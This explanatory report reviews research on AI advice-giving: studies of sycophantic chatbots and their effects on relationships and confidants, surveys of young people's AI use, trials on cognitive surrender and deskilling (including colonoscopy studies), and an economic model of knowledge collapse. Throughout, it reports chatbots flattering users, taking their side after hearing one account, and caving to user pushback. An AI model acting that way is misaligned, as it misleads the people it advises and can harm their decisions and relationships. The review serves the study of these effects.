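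This suggests that disapproval caused part of the effect in the *Science* paper. But Cheng and her co-authors found that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If that also happened in the later test, both groups would have felt supported, and the comparison would have understated the harm.

It is also unclear whether the people who discussed real conflicts were wrong to feel surer of themselves. Reddit users had judged the imagined disputes, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

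The researchers also did not follow up to see who apologised or whether any friendship suffered, so the experiments do not show how often agreeable advice leads someone to lose a confidant. Refusing to apologise can damage a relationship, and a habit of refusing could end one. But most close relationships survive many missing apologies, and the other person can apologise first or object to being blamed.

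### Whether people turn away from friends and family

Ibrahim and her co-authors also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

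Participants still preferred to take personal questions to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable AI than in the neutral group. People with the agreeable AI were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70. They did not spend significantly less time with others.

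Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because participants compared the people in their lives with the AI. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by those people than by the AI. In the agreeable group the difference was only 0.13 points, mainly because the AI seemed more understanding. In an earlier experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with an agreeable AI led participants to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. It also made them more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough.

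This suggests that people can also lose a confidant without a quarrel. Denise might have already discussed the subject with an AI and felt understood at once, so she doesn't raise it with her husband and he has no chance to disagree.

The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the shift towards asking the AI appeared early and then persisted. A strong loop should make the shift keep growing, though three weeks may be too short to see this. People who used no AI answered only the opening and closing surveys, so the weekly figures on time and satisfaction cannot show whether even a neutral AI adviser affects people's social lives.

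In the same trial, Cheng and colleagues found that people made slightly more oracle-style requests (requests for a verdict) to the agreeable and challenging AIs than to the neutral one. Each person sent about 94 messages, so the difference of one percentage point is roughly one extra request per person in three weeks. The requests did not increase any faster with those AIs than with the neutral one. These results give only weak support to the idea that agreement makes people hand over more and more of their judgement.

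Other studies have looked at AI companions, which people use more for company than for advice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while another played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and after two, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot were replacing human contact.

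Studies of heavier use are more worrying but harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less by the end, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But an event during the trial, such as a break-up, could have made people both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. Participants as a whole also socialised less by the end, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain the fall.

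Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Those who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later. People who used it more heavily at the follow-up also spent less time with others in person. The researchers measured both at the same time, so they cannot tell whether using the chatbot reduced time with others or whether people who already had less company turned to it more. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

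Neither three-week trial found that AI significantly reduced people's contact with others, but both found changes in how people felt about human company. AI could still displace human contact over a year or longer, and that would matter more.

### Whom young people ask first

Most young people who ask AI for advice also have friends to ask. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so both were true of at least 61%. Those who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but Gallup could not determine whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

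Friends still tend to rank ahead of AI as confidants, though sometimes only narrowly. In a survey of 1,110 young South Korean jobseekers, 31% said they turned first to friends with a worry, 26% to AI, 18% to family and 13% to partners, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Jobseekers may have unusual worries, and some may hide their difficulties from their families. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 51% found it easy to discuss personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends, 61% with parents and 37% with a psychologist, according to The Express Tribune.

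Some people go to AI instead of another person. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which 13% of American adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had told no human. Among those under 30, 23% had confided in a chatbot before telling a person. But in a survey by the charity OnSide, 61% of young people had never chosen a chatbot over a human for advice or support, according to Futurism.

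Among American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 53% turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, according to a survey of 1,000 such users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University. These users make up about 27% of adults online. Most of them (59%) would still rather talk to friends or family than to AI, while 27% value the two equally and 11% prefer AI.

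These surveys show that young people now take some of their problems to AI. They cannot show that it has replaced the people they would have confided in, because they have no earlier answers from the same respondents. A teenager who tells a chatbot something she has told nobody else might otherwise have told a friend, or kept it to herself. But secrecy makes bad advice harder to catch. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed, and that most do not tell their parents.

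### Why training can produce agreeable models

Companies commonly train chatbots by asking people which answers they prefer, training a second model (a reward model) to predict those choices, and then adjusting the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that take their side, the reward model will score agreement highly and the training will make the chatbot more agreeable, even if nobody at the company intends this.

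People do seem to prefer AI that agrees with them. In the experiments in *Science*, participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source with similar questions. Ibrahim and her colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to think its advice was the most useful.

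Users also have trouble recognising flattery. Participants in the *Science* experiments often described the agreeable model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their view. Someone who wants an impartial opinion may therefore choose a flattering model by mistake and give it a good rating, which rewards the company for the flattery.

There is some direct evidence that reward models favour advisers that do the user's thinking. In the oracle study, Cheng and colleagues modified models to leave more of the judging to users, and a standard reward model gave the lowest scores to the models that changed most. This was partly because those models asked more clarifying questions, which the reward model scored as less helpful. But when Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to select answers, in the test described earlier, the rate of disempowering answers barely changed.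 The incentive is real, but its strength depends on how a company trains its models and what else it rewards.

### Training a model to push back

A company can decide to train against its users' immediate preferences. In spring 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people sought guidance. For example, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user wanted it to.

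Pressure from users was part of the cause. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. A user who keeps objecting, or who keeps adding evidence against her husband, can therefore lead Claude to agree with her even if its advice was balanced at first.

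Anthropic identified the ways people pushed back and used them to write artificial conversations about relationships. In training, Claude produced two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The grades were therefore based on a standard of good advice rather than on what the person wanted to hear, which ordinary approval training would have used.

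To test the result, Anthropic gave the new models real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

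The test used only conversations that had already gone wrong and that users had shared through the feedback button, so it does not show that the rate in everyday conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. A Claude model did the grading. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things also changed between the two versions. Anthropic did not check whether users accepted the franker advice, went to a more agreeable chatbot or got on better with their partners.

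Still, the result is evidence that chatbots need not become ever more flattering. It also suggests that changing the model is more promising than letting users choose its style, since most people in Ibrahim and her co-authors' experiment chose the agreeable one.

### When AI advice helps a relationship

AI advice can also help people understand and talk to each other. The Next Web quotes a man who used ChatGPT to work out how he and his wife might have misread each other in an argument. He said therapy had taught him to use it this way rather than for validation. Ashleigh Golden, a clinical psychologist, told Business Insider that AI can be a "pre-processing space" where someone turns a confused feeling into something they can say to their partner. In the Elon University survey, 39% of social users of AI found its advice on romantic or sexual problems very or moderately helpful, and another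 12% found it slightly helpful.

This evidence consists of personal accounts and users' own ratings, which are hard to interpret because people also rate flattery highly. A better test would take couples facing a difficult conversation, randomly assign one partner to prepare with an AI, with a friend or alone, and then ask both how it went. The answer from the partner who did not use the AI would be more useful.

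Agreement may be what people in harmful relationships need. A woman whose partner monitors her phone and has cut her off from her friends may ask a chatbot whether she is overreacting. If it tells her she isn't, she may become surer of herself and less willing to make amends. Both changes would be harms by the measures used in the *Science* experiments, but they could help her leave. She would also be relying on AI because her partner, rather than the AI, had driven away the people she used to ask. None of these studies measured whether AI advice helps people leave abusive relationships.

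Training against sycophancy could go wrong when the person asking is being abused. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is a model that agrees, after hearing only one side, that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Caution about one-sided accounts is sensible, but people who are being abused usually have only their own account to offer. A good adviser would ask what had happened, take the answer seriously and explain which behaviour is dangerous, whoever is to blame for the argument. A test that scores only how often a model disagrees with users could miss whether the model does this.

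## What happens to skill and judgement when AI help is taken away

The personal loop depends on reliance on AI making people worse at judging without it. Suppose Denise's chatbot gives the wrong price for a course and she believes it. She has made a mistake, but she may be as good at checking prices as ever. If the chatbot also compares the courses for her, she misses a chance to learn how to compare them, but she keeps the skills she already had. Her judgement has eroded only if she is now worse at comparing options on her own than before she started using the chatbot.

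Experiments have shown fairly clearly that people accept wrong answers while using AI, and that they learn less when it does the work for them. There is much less evidence that people lose abilities they already had.

### Accepting wrong answers from AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

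In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

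It is harder to say whether these people relied on the assistant too much. By these figures, the assistant raises a person's overall score if it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, assuming people would treat it the same way at other levels of accuracy. A chatbot that hadn't been sabotaged would almost certainly be right more often than that. But people did misjudge how confident to be. Their confidence averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time.

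The word "surrender" is also slightly too strong for the data. The experiment recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought, so someone who studied a wrong explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied it.

People rejected wrong advice more often when they had incentives and immediate feedback. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Wrong advice still harmed their performance. They got 45.5% of the puzzles right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to solve a puzzle without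 it.

By contrast, a 30-second time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. This fits the earlier experiments in which pressure had little consistent effect on reliance.

### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

AI advice can also affect whether people answer a question at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

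| Experiment | Participants | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | The same, with money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| Recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| Recorded answers on request, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| Recorded answers on request, with reminders of any payment | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
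| Recorded answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with AI.

Where money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. Under these rules, the average person with AI in the experiment with reminders would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

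Participants could have been delegating sensibly even though the AI was nearly always wrong, because they did not know it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its error rate rules this out. But under the study's payment rules, anyone who thinks a chatbot is right more than half the time should repeat its answer instead of declining to answer. That belief was not foolish, since newer models the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly. A better criticism is that participants became very confident in answers they could not check.

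The researchers conclude that AI makes people less willing to withhold an answer, not less able to, because money partly restored their willingness. These experiments are therefore not evidence that AI erodes judgement. They did not test whether AI users still declined to answer less often than other people after the AI was taken away.

### Learning less when AI does the work

To measure what people learn while using AI, researchers have to test them without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised Anthropic study in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

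The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

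The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
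| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only the average effect of access to AI is causal, and that the comparison between patterns of use is descriptive. Programmers who were more curious or more able may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

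*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial in schools with a similar result. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with a tutor based on GPT-4. Students with the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. Doing so well in practice could easily lead a student to believe she was learning well.

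The programmers and the students ended up knowing less than they would have without AI, but not less than when they started. This fits the gradual disempowerment argument, in which people never acquire skills, better than the idea that AI erodes skills they already have. The difference may not matter much to a new graduate, who would need a chatbot to compare job offers whether they had forgotten how or never learned.

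### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, come closer to testing for erosion, because two of their three experiments also measured participants' ability beforehand. Some of the 1,222 Americans they recruited worked through problems with an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone.

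| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after using AI / never had AI | Skipped: after using AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension, with a test beforehand | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which mostly removed weak performers from the group without AI, since the assistant could solve the problems for the group with it. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test given beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

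Part of the remaining gap may reflect the benefit of practice for people without AI rather than harm to those who had it. People without AI had just worked through 11 fraction problems themselves and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Comparing people with their own earlier scores is therefore more informative. Between the test beforehand and the final test, the AI group's scores fell by about 4 percentage points, while the scores of people who never had AI rose by 1. Within the AI group, scores fell by 11 points among people who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers and rose by 5 among those who had used it for hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who were already losing interest may have been the ones who asked for answers.

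The participants were probably making less effort, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. They earned the same whatever their scores and took the test immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day, or if their pay had depended on their scores.

Liu and colleagues suggest how a loss of effort could reinforce itself. When an AI answers in seconds, people come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder and asking the AI again becomes more attractive. This would be a version of the personal loop in which a person loses patience before she loses ability. It would explain why Denise pastes two job offers into the chat window before she has finished reading the second. The experiments did not offer participants the AI again, so they do not show whether those who had used it would have returned to it sooner.

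### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of erosion comes from experienced doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

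*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

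Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. They found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, at almost the same rate, 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

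The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who continued working without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations.

Patients examined later were younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so some differences could remain. Detection rates from similar centres that had not yet bought the system would have been a better check.

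Even if the AI caused the fall, these doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 27 years. A later study by Norwegian researchers cites evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking growths for them. If the Polish doctors kept looking this way when the AI was off, they would have missed growths they could still recognise. The missed growths would matter just as much to patients, but a change in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

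### What happened in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

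| | Before AI | While using AI | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse without AI at the end than at the start. Six doctors' rates fell, five rose and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of finding a polyp anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range includes a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things.

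Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore last only while people keep using AI. This would reassure people who give it up, but less so those who use it most days and occasionally have to manage without it.

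The Norwegian trial is also a weaker test of the loop than it first appears. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they had no reliance on it that could harm their skills. The less experienced doctors clearly benefited from it. But they were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, so growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

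Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after they began using it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Here too, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of experience. The evidence from colonoscopy gives some reason to think that AI can affect unaided work, but not that it causes a lasting loss of skill.

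### When AI makes people more capable

AI can improve people's skills when they do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. Their scores improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, enough to move an average person past about 84% of people who had not improved.

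In the mathematics trial, by contrast, the AI could do the student's work, and a redesigned tutor that withheld more help did less damage to exam results, according to Liu and colleagues. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls it plausible but not directly established that AI builds skill when the person does the thinking and weakens it when the AI does, because the trials randomised the design of the AI and only partly observed how people divided the thinking with it.

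Professional players of the board game Go have made better decisions in the years since programs stronger than any human appeared. They can study a program's moves at home but have to play tournament games without its help, so they keep practising and soon find out whether they have understood what they studied. Better training and stronger opponents may account for some of the improvement, but the players' own play did not decline even though superhuman advice was available every day.

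In the personal loop, then, relying on AI can reduce a person's ability. Whether it does so for ordinary users depends on what they ask for. In the fractions experiment that began with a test, 61% of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification. However, these people had no reason to want to learn fractions, and someone who has to live with a decision may be more curious.

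### Remedies and what they cost

Paying people for accuracy and telling them when they were wrong helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but both require someone to know the right answer. Most other remedies give people less AI help, or give it later.

One approach to preserving skill is to make AI help more expensive. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles. People first worked alone, then with no AI, costly AI or cheap AI, and then alone again. From the first phase to the last, scores rose in all three groups, by 1.95 points with no AI, 1.66 with costly AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. Even the difference between no AI and cheap AI was only weakly significant, so the result for costly AI is weak evidence that higher prices preserve skill. Higher prices would also fall hardest on people who use AI because they cannot afford other help.

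Designers can also slow people down. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think analytically, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. A related design has people write down their own decision before they see the advice. Everyone does this in the judge-adviser experiments described earlier, so those experiments cannot show whether it helps. Deciding first takes time and may lead people to cling to a poor first answer. The Osaka students who judged news articles, for instance, made too little use of their peers' estimates after committing to their own.

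Another option is to make people more aware of what they hand over to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking reduced how much they offloaded to AI assistants. This could help people like the chat donors described earlier, few of whom could name their own most common use of AI. The remedy should be judged by whether people who offload less then do better without AI.

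The most obvious remedy is to keep practising without AI, but it is unclear how much practice is enough. *The enrichment paradox*, the mathematical model described at the start, predicts that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of a person's capability. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors did about 47% of their examinations without it, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, the model's prediction is too optimistic, at least for this kind of work.

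Practice without AI can also harm other people. In Norway, less experienced doctors using AI found a larger polyp in about 8 more patients out of every 100 than they did before they had it. If a hospital switches the AI off so that trainees can practise, some patients may go home with a growth that it would have detected.

People may not keep to the rule either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second pilot after a stricter warning. These were paid participants in a short experiment. Someone facing a hard decision alone at home is unsupervised and has more reason to use AI.

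### Choices with no answer key

Choosing a career or a partner differs from finding polyps or solving puzzles, which makes some of these results more worrying and others less relevant.

Overconfidence is likely to carry over to personal decisions. Anyone can look up the colour of a turtle in a film, but a person who asks whether to marry may never learn whether the advice was good, because she cannot see how the other choice would have turned out. The feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers is therefore mostly missing. However, people know far more about their own lives than about the details of an obscure film, which gives them better grounds for disagreeing with a chatbot.

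The lost willingness to say "I don't know" could also matter more in personal decisions, where being unsure is often a good reason to wait, visit the workplace or talk to someone who has done the job. If a chatbot recommends one of two job offers within seconds, and its answer makes a person feel as sure as the participants in the film study did, she may stop looking before she has found out what she needs to know.

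Erosion through lack of practice is less obviously a danger for choices such as a career or a partner. Most people make these choices only a few times, so they have little practice to lose and may never have been good at them. The Polish doctors, by contrast, examined patients routinely and could fall into new habits within weeks. People do often practise the smaller skills that these choices draw on, such as reading a contract to the end, noticing what a job description leaves out, or working out what a friend meant by a remark. The reading comprehension experiment comes closest to testing these skills. People who hand over such small judgements every day could be less prepared for a large one, but no study here has followed people for long enough to test this.

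It is also hard to say what it would mean to get worse at such choices, because two sensible people can weigh pay against time with their children differently without either being wrong. But some parts of a life choice can be checked later. Researchers could ask people who have just accepted a job to predict their working hours, how well they will get on with their manager and whether they will still want the job in a year. The six-month trial of the personal loop outlined earlier could include such predictions in its unaided tests.

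## An economic model in which AI advice wears down shared knowledge

AI advice could do harm even if nobody's judgement got worse. A person who works out a problem herself often learns something that would help others, but if she asks an AI instead, others may never learn it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They conclude that AI advice can help everyone who uses it today and still, over generations, destroy the general knowledge that good decisions need. The result is purely theoretical, and it depends on how sharply people cut back on learning when AI does more for them.

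### Learning for oneself and for others

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as which retraining courses employers respect. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person, such as how long Denise's savings will last. Each kind is more useful to someone who has more of the other. Acemoglu and his co-authors also assume that knowledge of one's own case is useless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is useless to a doctor who does not understand the disease.

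Learning takes effort, *e*, and the same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. If Denise rings five clinics about billing jobs, she finds out whether any of them would hire her, which benefits only her. She also learns a little about the local job market, which could help other people if she mentions it on a forum. Her contribution to shared knowledge is so small that she ignores it when deciding how many clinics to ring.

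The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining errors. The precision of what a person knows about her own case, *Y*, is

*Y* = *Y*₀ + λ*e* + τ

Here *Y*₀ is what she already knew, λ is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about her case. Each addition to *Y* helps her less than the one before, so she gains less from her own effort when the AI's advice is more accurate.

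The community's stock of general knowledge, *X*, changes from one generation to the next:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + κ*e*) + *d*

Here κ is how well the community pools what people learn, and *d* is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. If people stop learning, *X* shrinks towards zero.

In the model, when the AI's advice improves, people gain less from learning for themselves, so they put less effort into it. Their own decisions do not suffer, because they cut back only as far as it benefits them. But they add less to shared general knowledge, so the next generation inherits less of it. That generation can do less with what it learns about its own circumstances, so it makes even less effort to learn.

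The AI's advice then becomes less useful too, because people lack the general knowledge to use it. The advice's accuracy about each person's case, τ, stays the same in the equations. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI systems also draw on what people have discovered, so in practice the advice could get worse.

This feedback resembles the social loop, except that nobody in the model loses a skill or relies too much on AI. Everyone makes the best use of the information they have, and the harm comes from people no longer gathering information that others could use.

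### When a decline becomes a collapse

Whether shared knowledge settles at a lower level or disappears depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1%. Shared knowledge can collapse only if effort responds strongly, with ε greater than 4. When ε is 4, a 10% fall in the return cuts effort by about a third.

The threshold comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep knowledge up to date. When shared knowledge is scarce, halving it reduces the return to effort by about 29% and the effort needed to maintain it by 75%. The stock can recover if the effort people make falls by less than 75%, which happens when ε is below 4. Above 4, effort falls by more and the stock keeps shrinking.

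The numbers below are illustrative, but they follow from the model's equations for a community with little shared knowledge. Suppose the community's stock of knowledge is steady until AI advice cuts the return to effort by a fifth.

| Shared knowledge, compared with before AI | Effort needed to maintain it | Effort people make if ε = 2 | Effort people make if ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64% | 26% |
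| 64% | 41% | 41% | 7% |
| 25% | 6% | 16% | 0.4% |

With the weaker response, the stock of shared knowledge shrinks to 64% of its old level and stays there, because people then make exactly the effort needed to maintain it. With the stronger response, they never make enough effort. At first they make about a quarter of the effort needed, and by the time the stock has fallen to 25% of its old level, they make only about a fifteenth.

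A community that starts with plenty of shared knowledge is safer. Even if ε is above 4, its shared knowledge can settle at a high level as long as it stays above a tipping point. As AI gets more accurate, that level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. If AI becomes more accurate than that, shared knowledge collapses however much the community started with, so a small improvement in AI could eventually cause a very large loss.

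Acemoglu and his co-authors expect effort to respond less in professions such as medicine, where everyone must complete years of training. Personal decisions have no such requirement. Denise can choose a course without studying the job market, so her effort could fall more sharply than a doctor's.

### How accurate the advice should be

In the model, people are best off in the long run when AI advice is fairly accurate but not as accurate as possible. Early improvements in accuracy help a lot and reduce shared knowledge only a little, but later ones help less, and each further loss of shared knowledge does more harm because less of it is left.

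If ε is above 4 and the community pools knowledge extremely well, the best accuracy approaches ε/(1 + ε) of the level that causes collapse, which is 80% when ε is 4 and 86% when it is 6. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the best policy stays clear of the tipping point. But a margin of less than a fifth would be thin for a regulator who couldn't measure either the best accuracy or the level that causes collapse.

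They propose that a regulator could make the AI's recommendations less accurate by adding random errors. If shared knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would suppress all AI advice until that knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the accuracy of the advice. This plan is optimal only because the calculation uses long-run averages, which ignore losses during a temporary ban. Those losses would fall on people who can't reach a doctor or afford a careers adviser.

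Improving how people share knowledge is a safer remedy because in the model it always makes people better off. MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI could erode shared knowledge but argue that a collapse is far from certain. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI. They expect the response to vary widely, because licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning regardless of what a chatbot can do.

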